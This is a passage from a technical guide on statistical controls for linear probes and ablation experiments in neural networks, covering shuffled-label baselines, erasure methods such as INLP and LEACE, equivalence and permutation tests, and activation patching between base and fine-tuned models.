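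How close it gets depends on the amount of data. Suppose that 60% of the labels are positive and the activations have 1,000 independent entries, rescaled to variance 1. The ideal score is the log odds of the base rate, 0.41, for every input. With n training examples and no penalty, the noise in the weights gives the scores a standard deviation of about

√(1,000 / (0.6 × 0.4 × n))

With 100,000 training examples, this value is 0.20, so the probe labels about 98% of new inputs positive. With 10,000, it is more than three times as large, and the probe labels roughly 70% positive. A penalty that shrinks the weights tenfold would raise that share to 100%. With equal classes, the probe predicts a mix of both classes regardless of the amount of training data.

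Comparing the refitted probe with the shuffled-label probe can help show why a probe predicts one class. If the two have a similar share predicted positive, spread of scores and held-out loss, the refitted probe has found no detectable signal. If the refitted probe has a clearly lower held-out loss, it has found a signal, and the base rate or the threshold explains why it predicts one class. If the refitted probe predicts one class but the shuffled-label probe predicts both, the two runs probably differ in some other way, such as the penalty. Repeating the shuffle shows how much these figures vary by chance, and the same repeats can be used to calculate a permutation p-value.

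The shuffle should preserve the structure of the data. If each text contributes 50 tokens that share one label, the researcher should shuffle labels between texts, not between tokens. Reusing the real probe's penalty for the control probe keeps the two equally flexible, while a new search will tend to choose a very strong penalty and produce an almost constant probe.

If a probe trained on shuffled labels beats chance on held-out data with real labels, there is a leak. For example, the code may have shuffled only some of the training labels. If the test labels are shuffled too, copies of a text in the training and test sets must not share a shuffled label, because the probe could memorise it.

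### Shuffling within positions

A full shuffle removes every link between activations and labels, including uninteresting ones. A researcher can instead shuffle labels only among inputs that share some feature, so the control probe can still use that feature but nothing else.

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, did this for position. They had two language models reason step by step about a question and recorded an activation at every token of the reasoning. They inserted each activation into a second run, in which the model had to answer the same question immediately. They labelled the activation "recovering" if the answer was correct and "failed" otherwise. They trained a linear probe to predict this label from the activation alone.

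Activations from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often than later ones. A probe could therefore score well just by working out how far into the reasoning a token is. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained two control probes to measure this:

- For the origin control, they gave all activations at the same position one random label. A probe can succeed at this only by recognising the position.
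- For the within-position control, they shuffled the real labels among the activations at each position. Every position kept its real success rate, but the labels no longer showed which questions recovered.

The table gives average AUROCs over 25 reasoning tasks.

| Model | Real labels | Origin control | Within-position control |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 |

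The within-position control is the more relevant one because it measures how much a probe gains from each position's actual success rate. This gain was small, 0.03 to 0.05 above chance, so most of the real probes' performance must come from differences between activations at the same position.

Mehrafarin and Konstas report that the real probe beat the within-position control in all 50 combinations of model and task. In the weakest case, Qwen on questions about causes, the AUROC was 0.524 with real labels and about 0.48 with shuffled ones. The real probe's AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.053 across parts of the data, so this case is better treated as showing no signal.

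The design is easy to apply to interventions such as ablation. If prompt length predicts harmfulness, the researcher can sort the prompts into bands of similar length, shuffle the labels within each band and refit the probe on the ablated activations. The performance gap between this probe and one trained on the real labels then measures how much information about harmfulness remains after ablation, beyond what length predicts.

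### A probe for an unrelated property

If a refitted probe for harmfulness fails after an ablation, the ablation may have removed the information about harmfulness, or it may have damaged the activations more generally. To distinguish these cases, the researcher trains another probe on the same edited activations for a property that the ablation should not have affected, such as the language of the prompt. If this probe works, the activations still carry usable information and the pipeline can extract it. The profession classifier that lost only two points after LEACE had erased gender is one such control.

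In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) make control probes a standard part of testing erasure methods. They erased gender, safety and sycophancy from the activations of 13 language models. Before and after each edit, they trained probes for a second property, such as profession for gender and helpfulness for safety. They then compared the methods under fixed limits on how much accuracy the second property could lose. LEACE kept this loss within one percentage point in 38 of 39 settings. But a new non-linear probe could still predict the erased property about 19 points better than the majority class, so the control does not measure whether the erasure was complete.

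The choice of control property can determine the result. In photographs of faces, Avitan and colleagues erased each of 40 attributes and used either the five most correlated or the five least correlated attributes as controls. When they erased "male", the strongly correlated controls included wearing lipstick, whose correlation with "male" is about 0.80 in absolute value. Their best method stayed within the tighter of two limits for 39 attributes with weakly correlated controls, but for only 19 with strongly correlated ones. Some of the loss in the second case is unavoidable, since removing "male" removes much of what predicts lipstick. To detect general damage, a researcher should choose a control property with almost no correlation to the target.

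The control should also be about as hard to decode as the target. Suppose an intervention cuts every separation between class means to 47% of its original value. A control property with a separation of 10 standard deviations falls to 4.7, and its probe is still 99% accurate. A target with a separation of 2 falls to 0.94, and its probe drops from 84% to 68%. The researcher might wrongly conclude that the intervention selectively damaged the target. Several controls with a range of accuracies before the intervention would reveal that it damaged other properties too.

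### Random directions and subspaces

Another way to test whether an effect is specific is to compare it with the effect of removing a random subspace of the same dimension. This test is very easy to pass for a single direction, because removing a random direction from activations with 4,096 entries removes on average 1/4,096 of the squared distance between the class means. Almost any deliberately chosen direction will have a larger effect.

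Jiang therefore also used random directions whose variance across inputs was within 20% of the variance along the probe's direction. In all 32 settings, ablating these directions removed at most 0.4% of the network's accuracy above chance, so the amount of variance removed does not explain any larger drop from ablating the probe's direction. One way to find such directions is to draw random combinations of the directions with the most variance and keep those whose variance matches. For a frozen probe, it would be sensible to also match the mean component along the direction, because removing a large mean can shift every score.

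For methods such as INLP that remove many directions, the matching control is a random subspace of the same dimension. If the spread within each class is the same in every direction, removing k random directions out of D multiplies the separation between the classes by about

√(1 − k/D)

Removing 100 of 128 directions leaves 47% of the separation. A strong signal can survive that, but a weak one may not.

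Jiang measured the share of its above-chance accuracy that each network lost after ablation. On the parity and permutation tasks, networks had lost at most 4.9% when a single probe direction was ablated, which suggested that they hardly used what the probes read. But in nine of ten combinations of network and task, removing the subspace found by INLP caused a loss of 78% to 98%, compared with at most 3.9% for random subspaces of the same dimension. In the tenth, a version of Mamba on parity, the loss averaged 46% and varied widely between seeds.

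In many of these runs, INLP reached its limit of 100 directions while a new probe could still beat chance. The performance losses therefore show that the networks depended on the removed directions, and complete erasure might have reduced performance further.

On bracket depth, the random control was itself destructive. The table shows the average share of accuracy above chance that each network lost.

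| Network | 32 INLP directions | 32 random | 100 INLP directions | 100 random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.83 | 0.04 | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| Mamba | 0.56 | 0.03 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.35 |
| LSTM | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| GRU | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.90 | 0.64 |

The transformer lost 93% of its accuracy above chance when 100 directions were removed, but it would have lost 59% if the same number of random directions had been removed. With 32 directions removed, the difference from random removal is much clearer for the transformer and both versions of Mamba, and weaker for the LSTM and the GRU. The number of classes may explain why random removal lowers accuracy here but not on parity. A network that has to distinguish eleven depths probably keeps neighbouring depths closer together than a parity network keeps its two classes.

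Larger networks show a similar contrast. Removing 256 random directions out of 768 lowered the pretrained models' parity scores by at most 0.024, compared with 0.71 and 0.89 for the INLP directions. On bracket depth, however, removing as many random directions lowered one model's score by 0.418. Results at several sizes are therefore more informative than a single comparison at the largest size.

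Removing random directions can also make a frozen probe predict one class for every input. Suppose the probe's scores average +2 for one class and −2 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class, and its bias of −12 cancels an average w·h of 12. Removing a random half of the directions reduces the average w·h to about 6 but leaves the bias at −12, so the class means become about −5 and −7, with a standard deviation of 0.71. The probe then labels every input negative, although its AUROC is still 0.98. If a targeted ablation and a random one of the same size both have this effect, the one-class output is not evidence about the target property. Mean ablation avoids this shift in the scores.

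### The controls in amnesic probing

Amnesic probing, the method of Elazar and colleagues, erases a property from a language model's activations and measures how much worse the model predicts words. One control removes the same number of random directions instead. The other restores the property to test whether its absence explains the worse predictions.

The second control attaches a short vector to each edited activation that states the correct value of the property, such as "noun", and retrains the layer that predicts words. If accuracy recovers, the missing property can account for the damage. Erasing coarse parts of speech from BERT lowered accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, and adding the correct tags raised it to 97.3%. For types of grammatical dependency, accuracy recovered only to 73.8%, so the erasure had also removed other things the model needed.

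A better target for full recovery is about 97% to 98%, rather than the original 94.1%, because adding the correct tags to unedited activations and retraining raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points. With fine-grained tags, accuracy recovered to 92.7%, which is 1.4 points below the original but about 5 points below the better target.

Elazar and colleagues considered assigning each word a random tag as a further control but thought this unsuitable. Erasing the information a probe needs to predict those tags means erasing the identity of words, which a model that predicts words depends on.

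Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment with three erasure methods. Mean projection removes one direction per class, which runs from the mean of that class to the mean of the others. Each cell gives BERT's word-prediction accuracy after erasure, then after removing random directions, with the number of directions in brackets. Accuracy was 94.1% without removal.

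| Method | Dependency types | Fine-grained tags | Coarse tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, original study | 7.1%, 12.3% (738) | 12.3%, 56.5% (585) | 61.9%, 89.7% (264) |
| INLP, repeated | 8.7%, 4.7% (779) | 14.6%, 4.9% (765) | 73.0%, 90.2% (240) |
| Mean projection | 79.5%, 94.0% (41) | 65.4%, 93.9% (45) | 86.9%, 94.1% (12) |
| LEACE | 86.8%, 93.7% (41) | 71.0%, 94.0% (45) | 90.2%, 94.0% (12) |

In the repeated INLP experiment, random removal did more damage than erasure for two of the three properties. Under this control, those two results provide no evidence that BERT uses those properties. With mean projection and LEACE, erasure always did more damage than random removal, which did almost none.

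The INLP failures are more informative about the control than about BERT. BERT's activations have 768 entries, so 779 directions can't all be independent, and removing that many random ones leaves essentially nothing. BERT's word predictor then receives the same vector for every word and must always make the same prediction. The 4.7% is presumably how often that prediction is right. In the original study's test on masked words, erasing dependency types and removing 820 random directions both gave exactly 4.67%. A language model whose activations have been erased therefore also predicts one class for every input, and comparing two such models can't show which directions mattered.

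The original and repeated results for fine-grained tags also differ. After random directions were removed, accuracy was 56.5% in the original run and 4.9% in the repeated run, mainly because the repeated run removed 765 directions instead of 585. This control is fragile because its result depends heavily on when INLP stops. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues recommend starting with mean projection, which takes less compute than LEACE and gave similar results.

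### Scores that start from the constant predictor

Accuracy, selectivity and AUROC all need a separate baseline. Some scores from information theory already include one, so a probe that ignores its input gets zero.

Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define how much information about a label Y a given family of predictors V can extract from an input X. V might be all linear probes. Let H_V(Y|X) be the lowest average log loss that any predictor in V can reach, and H_V(Y) the lowest that it can reach while ignoring X. The usable information is the difference:

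I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

For linear probes, H_V(Y) is L₀, the loss of the best constant predictor. Usable information is therefore L₀ minus the loss of the best linear probe. It can't be negative, because the family of linear probes includes constant predictors. Linear guardedness implies that it is zero.

Measuring usable information reveals signals that accuracy misses. In the earlier example with 5% positives, the probe was barely more accurate than a constant predictor, but it extracted 0.024 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms), reducing the uncertainty about the label by 12%.

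The definition uses the best probe in the family, so a frozen probe gives only a lower bound, and that bound can be far below zero. In case A, where all scores had shifted by 5, the frozen probe's log loss is about 1.54, which is 0.84 worse than the constant predictor's 0.69. A new bias raises the estimate to +0.51 nats, and Platt scaling raises it to +0.63. In case B, the frozen probe is also worse than a constant predictor, but recalibrating its scores raises the estimate only to 0.

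Pimentel and colleagues estimate mutual information with the same subtraction but place no limit on the probe. Limiting the probe makes the score useful for interventions, because an intervention that scrambles a property without destroying it lowers the information that linear probes can use but leaves the mutual information unchanged.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how many bits someone would need to send the labels to a receiver who already has the activations. Elazar and colleagues describe this as the information needed to transmit both the probe and the labels it predicts. In the version called online coding, the sender divides the data into blocks that end at examples t₁, t₂ and so on. With K classes, the first block costs log₂ K bits per label. Both sides then train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use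 its probabilities to encode the next block:

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1 | their activations)

Here pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks. Suppose there are 1,000 labels from two equally common classes. The first 100 labels take 100 bits to encode. If the average loss is 0.9 bits on the next 100 labels, 0.6 on the next 200 and 0.3 on the last 600, the total is 100 + 90 + 120 + 180 = 490 bits. With a constant predictor, the total would be about 1,000 bits.

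This score rewards a probe for learning quickly as well as for its final accuracy, so it addresses memorisation without a control task. A probe that memorises a tag for each word can't predict the tag of a word it hasn't seen, so encoding each new word's tag takes many bits. Voita and Titov describe a second code that directly counts the bits needed to encode the probe's weights.

Compression is n log₂ K, the number of bits needed to send n labels from K classes without a probe, divided by L, the online code length with the probe. The numerator treats all classes as equally likely, so a constant predictor can score above 1 when the classes are unequal. With 10,000 labels of which 5% are positive, a probe that outputs the base rate for every input needs only about 2,860 bits, a compression of 3.5. Subtracting L from the constant predictor's code length instead gives a score of zero to a probe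 that does no better than the constant predictor. After a successful erasure, this difference should be close to zero or slightly negative, because early probes trained on small blocks fit noise and predict the next block worse than the base rate would.

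## How much data a finding of no signal needs

Suppose a refitted probe has an AUROC of 0.525 after an ablation, on 100 test examples of each class. This is not significantly above chance, which means only that the data are compatible with a true AUROC of 0.5. It does not show that the ablation removed the property, because a result of 0.525 would also be unsurprising if the true AUROC were 0.57. A researcher can claim that the probe is at chance, meaning that any remaining signal is too small to matter, only if the data rule out larger values.

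### The standard error of AUROC

If a probe's scores carry no information about the class, its AUROC varies around 0.5 from one test set to another. With n₁ positive and n₂ negative examples, the standard error is

SE = √[(n₁ + n₂ + 1) / (12·n₁·n₂)]

If a probe has no signal, about 95% of measured AUROCs fall within 1.96 standard errors of 0.5. To have an 80% chance of a significant result in a one-sided test at the 5% level, the true AUROC must be about 2.49 standard errors above 0.5.

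| Test examples per class | SE | 95% half-width | True AUROC detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.058 | 0.114 | 0.64 |
| 100 | 0.041 | 0.080 | 0.60 |
| 300 | 0.024 | 0.046 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.025 | 0.53 |
| 5,000 | 0.006 | 0.011 | 0.51 |

The standard error depends mostly on the size of the smaller class. A test set of 50 positive and 950 negative examples gives about the same standard error as one with 100 of each.

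A signal that survives in only a few inputs is especially easy to miss. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* calculates that with 300 test inputs, even a perfect signal must be present in about 5% to 6% of them to have a 50% chance of detection. On synthetic data, trained probes needed the signal to be present in about 2 to 2.5 times the theoretical minimum share of inputs. An ablation that failed to remove the signal from 5% of inputs could therefore look completely successful.

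The formula is exact for a frozen probe on independent test inputs without tied scores. It underestimates how much AUROC varies in cross-validation, which tests a probe on each part of the data after training it on the other parts. The same paper reports that in five-part cross-validation on pure noise, AUROC varied 1.17 to 1.31 times as much as the formula predicts. A test with a nominal false-positive rate of 5% had an actual rate of 7% to 11%. Multiplying the standard error by 1.4 brought the rate below 5%.

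Repeating the cross-validation with new random splits doesn't solve this, because every repeat uses the same examples. When *Cross-validation failure* (2017) treated five repeats as independent and divided the standard error by √5, the false-positive rate rose to between 22% and 37%. The paper also replaced the trained classifier with the best possible one, which didn't depend on the data, and the estimated accuracies varied about as much as before. The variation came from the small test sets, so only more test examples can reduce it.

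### Testing for a negligible signal

An equivalence test can show that a signal is negligible. Before looking at the results, the researcher chooses a margin δ, the largest distance from 0.5 that would be too small to matter. Two one-sided tests then check whether the data rule out an AUROC of 0.5 + δ or more and an AUROC of 0.5 − δ or less. If both tests reject at the 5% level, the AUROC is equivalent to chance within that margin. The smallest margin for which this works is

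|AUROC − 0.5| + 1.645·SE

With 100 examples of each class, a measured AUROC of 0.525 is only enough to conclude that the true AUROC is within 0.092 of chance. With 1,000 of each, the same measurement is enough to conclude that it is within 0.046. The measured AUROC is then also significantly above chance, so the probe has detected a signal, but one that counts as negligible if the margin is set at 0.05.

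The margin should depend on how much an undetected signal could matter for the intended use. If the scores in both classes are normally distributed with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.55 limits balanced accuracy to 53.5%, which may be acceptable for some purposes but not others. If there is no signal, the researcher needs about 570 test examples of each class for an 80% chance of showing that the AUROC is within 0.05 of 0.5, and about 3,600 of each class for the same chance of showing that it is within 0.02.

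*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), a study of a benchmark for sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with the user), uses equivalence tests to separate confirmed null results from unresolved ones. It counts the position effect in one model's free-form answers as a confirmed null because the effect was equivalent to zero within 4.5 percentage points. For multiple-choice answers, it had fewer items and a bound of 15.2 points, so it calls that result unresolved.

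In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) reports the smallest equivalence margin the data support instead of choosing one. He altered language models' activations and asked the models whether anything had changed. Over 11,216 pairs of altered and unaltered runs, the answers had an AUROC of 0.5007, and the equivalence test bounded the effect below 0.15 percentage points. A model fine-tuned to report such changes reached an AUROC of about 1.0 in the same pipeline, so the pipeline could detect a signal.

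That bound is much tighter than the formula for untied scores would give, where 1.645 standard errors is about 0.6 points. This is probably because many of the answers were identical. If every score is the same, AUROC is 0.5 in any test set and its standard error is 0. One of Ferrara's models gave the same yes-or-no answer in every usable trial, for an AUROC of exactly 0.500, but its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.647. Likewise, a very precise 0.5 from a probe with constant scores doesn't show whether the activations contain a signal.

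### Finding out what the probe could have detected

The standard error accounts only for noise in the test set. A refitted probe can also miss a signal because it learned a poor direction from too few training examples. This is a serious problem when the activations have more dimensions than the training set has examples.

Suppose the activations have D independent entries with a standard deviation of 1 in each class, and the class means are a distance d apart. The probe scores inputs along the difference between the class means of n training examples per class. Noise adds about 2D/n to the squared length of this difference, so the separation on new inputs is roughly

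d² / √(d² + 2D/n)

The table gives the resulting AUROC for D = 4,096.

| True separation d | Ideal probe | 5,000 training examples per class | 500 training examples per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.98 |

With 500 training and 100 test examples per class, this probe would detect a separation of 1 only about half of the time, so it could easily miss a substantial signal. The separation has to be about 1.25 for an 80% chance of detecting it, and an ideal probe would then have an AUROC of 0.81.

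Real activations have correlated entries with unequal variances, so it is better to measure the detectable separation than to calculate it. The researcher can do this with the planted-signal test for training faults, by running the whole pipeline, including the penalty search and the significance test, a few hundred times for each length of the planted vector and recording how often the result is significant.

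The detectable effect size is the smallest separation that gives a significant result in 80% of runs. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) uses a similar simulation to plan comparisons between two probes, and also treats 80% as the usual minimum. A good planted vector is the difference between the class means before the intervention, scaled down. The researcher can then report, for instance, that the pipeline would have detected a quarter of the original difference.

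Researchers have to measure the separation on data they didn't use to find the direction. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* estimated the separation between two classes with identical distributions, using 300 examples with 768 entries each. The true separation was 0, but the ordinary estimate was 3.24 standard deviations. An estimate that compared the difference in one half of the data with the difference in the other half was 0.50.

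### Permutation tests

A permutation test doesn't need a formula for the standard error. The researcher shuffles the labels m times, refits the probe each time, and counts the number b of shuffles whose AUROC is at least as high as the real one. The p-value is

p = (b + 1)/(m + 1)

The formula adds 1 because the real labelling is one of the possible arrangements. If none of 99 shuffles reaches the real AUROC, p is 0.01. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) points out that much software uses b/m instead, which understates p by about 1/m and can give exactly 0. A p-value of 0 also stays 0 after any correction for multiple tests. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that the formula with the added 1 is exact under certain conditions, including that the shuffles all give different arrangements and none repeats the original.

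The number of shuffles or random directions limits how small p can be. Jiang compared probe directions with 500 random ones, so the smallest possible p was 1/501, or about 0.002. A researcher who tests 24 layers and divides the 5% level by 24 needs at least 479 shuffles for any result to be significant.

A permutation test of a refitted probe has to repeat the full training procedure for each shuffle, so that the spread of the shuffled AUROCs includes the extra variation from cross-validation. For a frozen probe, shuffling the test labels is enough. Accuracy is a poor statistic for either test if the probe always predicts the same class, because on a balanced test set every shuffle also gives 50% accuracy and p is 1. AUROC can still detect a signal in the scores.

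A large p-value doesn't show that the signal is absent, no matter how many shuffles were run. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) counts a probe as successful only if its accuracy is significantly higher than that of shuffled-label probes and at least 5% higher on average. This rule guards against false and trivial positives, but a probe that fails it may still have found a small signal.

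### Examples that share a template or topic

Ten prompts from one template give less information than ten unrelated prompts. Suppose each class in a test set has 1,000 examples, made from 50 templates with 20 prompts each. No template is used for both classes, and scores within a template have a correlation of 0.3. The variance of AUROC is then about 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7 times as large as it would be with independent examples, and the half-width of the 95% confidence interval is 0.066 instead of 0.025. The 1,000 examples per class give about as much information as 150 independent ones.

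*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) acknowledges this problem in its results. The confidence interval for one probe effect ran from −0.334 to 0.139 standard deviations, just within the smallest detectable effect of ±0.335. But the 195 measurements came from only 75 prompts. If measurements from the same prompt were completely redundant, the smallest detectable effect would be about 0.54.

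The remedy is to treat the group as the unit throughout the analysis, as Villuri and colleagues did with their 30 logical structures. They tested their probes on one held-out structure at a time and shuffled labels only within structures. They computed confidence intervals with a bootstrap, which recalculates the AUROC on many random samples drawn with replacement from the data, and they sampled whole structures rather than single questions.

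If every example in a group has the same label, the researcher should shuffle labels between groups. With three harmful and three harmless templates, there are only 20 ways to assign the labels, so p can't be below 0.05 however many prompts each template has.

### Accuracy below chance

A probe that detects no signal can score far below 50%. The extreme case is leave-one-out testing on balanced data, where the AUROC can be 0. Holding out an example leaves its class in the minority, so a predictor that always predicts the majority class of its training set has 0% accuracy. *The Same Analysis Approach* (Görgen, Hebart and colleagues, 2017) credits this observation to Kohavi (1995).

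Real probes show a milder version of this effect. In *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024) trained penalised logistic regression on random data and got an average AUROC of 0.23. For each held-out example, removing one random training example of the opposite class brought the average back to about 0.5, because every training set then had the same class balance. The bias can cancel a weak real signal, so an AUROC of 0.5 from uncorrected leave-one-out testing is poor evidence that the signal is gone. It also lowers the scores of strongly regularised probes the most, which can distort the choice of penalty.

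Other features of the data can cause the same problem. Suppose the activations reflect only a prompt's format, and each format is equally common in both classes. If the held-out prompts are harmful ones in format A and harmless ones in format B, the training set is left with more harmless than harmful prompts in A and the reverse in B. The probe learns to predict the class from this imbalance and gets the held-out prompts wrong. Görgen and colleagues describe a small experiment of this kind with 0% accuracy. They recommend running the same pipeline on each design variable alone, here the format, and on simulated data with no signal.

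An ordinary random split can have this effect on a small set of true and false statements. Suppose ten statements mention Peru, five true and five false. If the training set gets all five true ones and three of the false ones, the two left for testing are both false. A probe that has learned to associate Peru with truth gets both wrong. With thousands of dimensions, a probe can learn many such associations, and they tend to fail on the test set.

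One remedy is to draw the training and test sets separately, with replacement, from the full dataset. The training set then no longer determines which statements are left for testing. But some statements will be in both sets. If the researcher draws 500 training statements from 1,500, about 28% of the test statements will also be in the training set, and a probe that memorises them could reach 64% accuracy without any real signal. To support a claim that no signal remains, it is safer to keep all statements about a country on the same side of the split, or to collect more data.

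### Random seeds and the choice of layer

A random seed can control the data split, the probe's starting weights or the training of the network itself. New splits of one dataset show how stable the probe is on that data, but a claim about a type of network requires several independently trained networks. Jiang used four per setting, which is sometimes too few. Mamba's average loss on parity after INLP was 46%, with a standard deviation of 40 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from below 0% to above 100%, so these four runs can't show whether the subspace matters.

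Differences between seeds can also come from the choice of layer. In Jiang's Mamba runs on bracket depth, the seeds split between two tied layers, and ablation lowered relative accuracy by 0.12 to 0.14 at one layer and by 0.000 at the other. If two seeds had landed on each layer, the average drop would have been about 0.065 with a standard deviation of 0.075, which would look like a small, unreliable effect even though the effect at each layer was consistent.

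Choosing the layer by its test score creates false signals. If 24 layers carry no signal and their AUROCs vary independently, the highest AUROC will average about 0.58 with 100 test examples per class. Neighbouring layers usually have similar AUROCs, so the real bias is smaller. Villuri and colleagues avoided this bias by choosing the layer using only the training structures each time, and for their smallest model they chose layer 18 all 30 times. In a permutation test, the researcher can instead repeat the layer search for every shuffle and compare the best AUROC from the real labels with the best from each shuffle.

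Reporting only a layer where the probe fails can make the signal seem gone from the whole network. A claim about the whole network needs an equivalence test at every layer. Because every test has to succeed, each can use the ordinary 5% level without a correction for multiple tests.

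## Testing whether the model's own representation changed

A refitted probe shows how well a linear classifier can read a property at one layer and one token position of the changed network. Suppose a harmfulness probe's accuracy falls from 98% to 55% after an ablation, and refitting doesn't help. The model may still represent harmfulness at other layers or token positions. If refitting restores the 98%, the model may still have stopped using the information. In both cases the researcher has to examine the rest of the network and the model's behaviour.

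### What may have happened to the property

| What happened | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| The property moved to another layer or token | New probes find it there, and found it less well there before the intervention |
| Its direction rotated | A refitted probe works, but the old and new probes fail on each other's activations |
| The network now holds it non-linearly | Linear refits fail, and a small multi-layer perceptron succeeds |
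| Later components rebuilt it | Probes fail at the edited layer but work at later ones, and blocking certain components stops this |
| The network lost it | All probes fail from some layer onward, and so does the model on tasks that need the property |
| The model stopped using it | Probes work as before, but the model's answers no longer depend on the property |

Several of these can happen together. A claim that the model has lost information about whether a request is harmful should also specify the layer where the loss begins. Harmfulness depends on the request's text, which always enters the network at the first layer, so an intervention can remove that information only from some layer onward.

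### Probes at other layers and tokens

To look for a property that has moved, the researcher trains probes at every layer and several token positions in both the original and the changed network. With 32 layers and five positions, this takes 320 probes across the two networks, but the researcher needs only one pass over the data in each network to record all the activations.

The grid for the original network is essential because most properties are readable in many places. Suppose harmfulness was readable from layer 10 to layer 30, and after an ablation at layer 15 it is readable only at layers 10 to 14 and 20 to 30. Harmfulness was already readable at layer 20 before the ablation, so it didn't move there. The ablation made it unreadable at layers 15 to 19, and the remaining question is how the signal gets past those layers.

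If the ablation edited only the last token, the property may reach later layers through other tokens. The tokens of the request still carry it, and attention in a later layer can copy it back to the last token. Repeating the ablation at all tokens tests this.

The layer where a probe is most accurate can be a poor place to look for effects on the model. Jiang fine-tuned pretrained models to track bracket depth and ablated the probe's direction at each layer in turn. In a 12-layer Pythia model, the probe was most accurate at the last layer (98.8%), but ablation had the largest effect four layers earlier, where it lowered the model's accuracy by 30 percentage points. In a 24-layer Mamba model, ablation lowered accuracy by 0.7 points at the layer with the best probe and by 46 points four layers earlier. These drops varied a lot between seeds, with standard deviations of about 20 points at the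 layers where the drops were largest, but the largest drop came before the best probe layer in all three pretrained models.

### Comparing probe directions

The cosine between the old and new probes' weights is an easily misread test for rotation, because the weights depend on the noise in the activations as well as on the difference between the classes. Suppose the class means differ equally in two entries, each with independent noise of standard deviation 1. The best weights are then proportional to (1, 1). If an intervention raises the standard deviation of the noise in the second entry to 3, the best weights become proportional to (1, 1/9). The cosine between the two probes is 0.78, an angle of 39°, although the class means haven't moved.

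Limited data also lowers the cosine. Take activations with 4,096 independent entries of standard deviation 1 and class means 4 apart, and estimate the difference between the means twice, from separate samples of 500 examples per class. The two estimates have a cosine of about

d² / (d² + 2D/n) = 16 / (16 + 16.4) = 0.49

Both estimates come from the same network and give probes with an AUROC of 0.98. A researcher who compared one probe from before an intervention with one from after it could easily mistake a cosine of 0.49 for evidence that the representation had rotated a lot. The right baseline is the cosine between two probes trained on separate halves of the original network's data.

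When two networks are trained from different random starting points, corresponding entries of their activation vectors have no shared meaning, so the cosine between their probes is uninformative.

Transferring probes between the networks is a more direct test. The researcher trains a probe on each network and tests each probe on both. If each probe works on its own network but fails on the other, the direction has changed in a way that matters for reading the property. AUROC is the right measure because adding a constant to every score doesn't change it.

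In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) ran this test on six open language models before and after post-training, the training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. The models had to judge whether German texts were written by a human or an AI. Laubrock rescaled each version's activations using that version's own means and standard deviations, then converted each AUROC into d′, the separation d that would produce that AUROC if both classes' scores were normal with equal spread.

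At the tokens of the text itself, moving a probe between versions reduced separation by at most 0.15 at any depth, averaged over the models. Many of these probes were at the highest measurable value, so a loss could have gone undetected. On short chat messages, where the probes were below that maximum, the largest loss was 0.16. At the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, the loss grew with depth and averaged between 0.7 and 1.9 in the top third of the network.

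Rotation is only part of the explanation at the last token. In four of the six model families, probes trained and tested on the post-trained version also did worse than those trained and tested on the base version, by 0.38 to 0.90 on at least one collection of texts. Post-training had therefore both reorganised the activations at that token and made the property harder for probes to read.

### Patching between the original and the changed network

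Probes can't show whether a difference in the activations affects the model's answers. Activation patching can, because it copies activations from one run into another and measures the effect on the output. To compare an original network with a fine-tuned version of it:

1. Run one network, the donor, on a prompt and store its residual stream at one layer.
2. Run the other network, the recipient, on the same prompt.
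3. At that layer, overwrite the recipient's residual stream with the donor's at chosen tokens.
4. Let the recipient's remaining layers finish, and record its answer.

The share of the difference that the patch transfers is

(patched recipient − recipient) / (donor − recipient)

where each term is a score on the task. The researcher should run the patch in both directions. Copying original states into the changed network tests whether they restore the old behaviour, and copying changed states into the original network tests whether they are enough to produce the new one. The method relies on both networks using the same coordinates, which is plausible when one is a fine-tuned copy of the other. For an ablation, copying the original state back at the edited site simply undoes the edit, so the informative patches are at later layers.

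The task score should not depend on the model's threshold either. Laubrock found that the model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts in 23 of 36 conditions. The score is therefore the d′ of the difference between the log probabilities of the two answers.

The table shows the result for Apertus, an open 8-billion-parameter model, on summaries of textbook chapters. The patches are at layer 16 of 32, and the fine-tuned version is the model after the first stage of post-training.

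| Recipient | No patch | Donor's states at the text | Donor's states after the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.43 | 0.43 | −0.42 |
| Fine-tuned model | −0.04 | −0.11 | 0.41 |

Exchanging the states of the text had almost no effect. The whole difference between the versions came from the states of the tokens after the text, which contain the question and the cue for the answer. With the fine-tuned states at those tokens, the base model did worse than the fine-tuned model itself, so the share of the difference transferred was about 180%. The share can exceed 100% because a hybrid of two networks can behave unlike either of them, so these numbers are only approximate.

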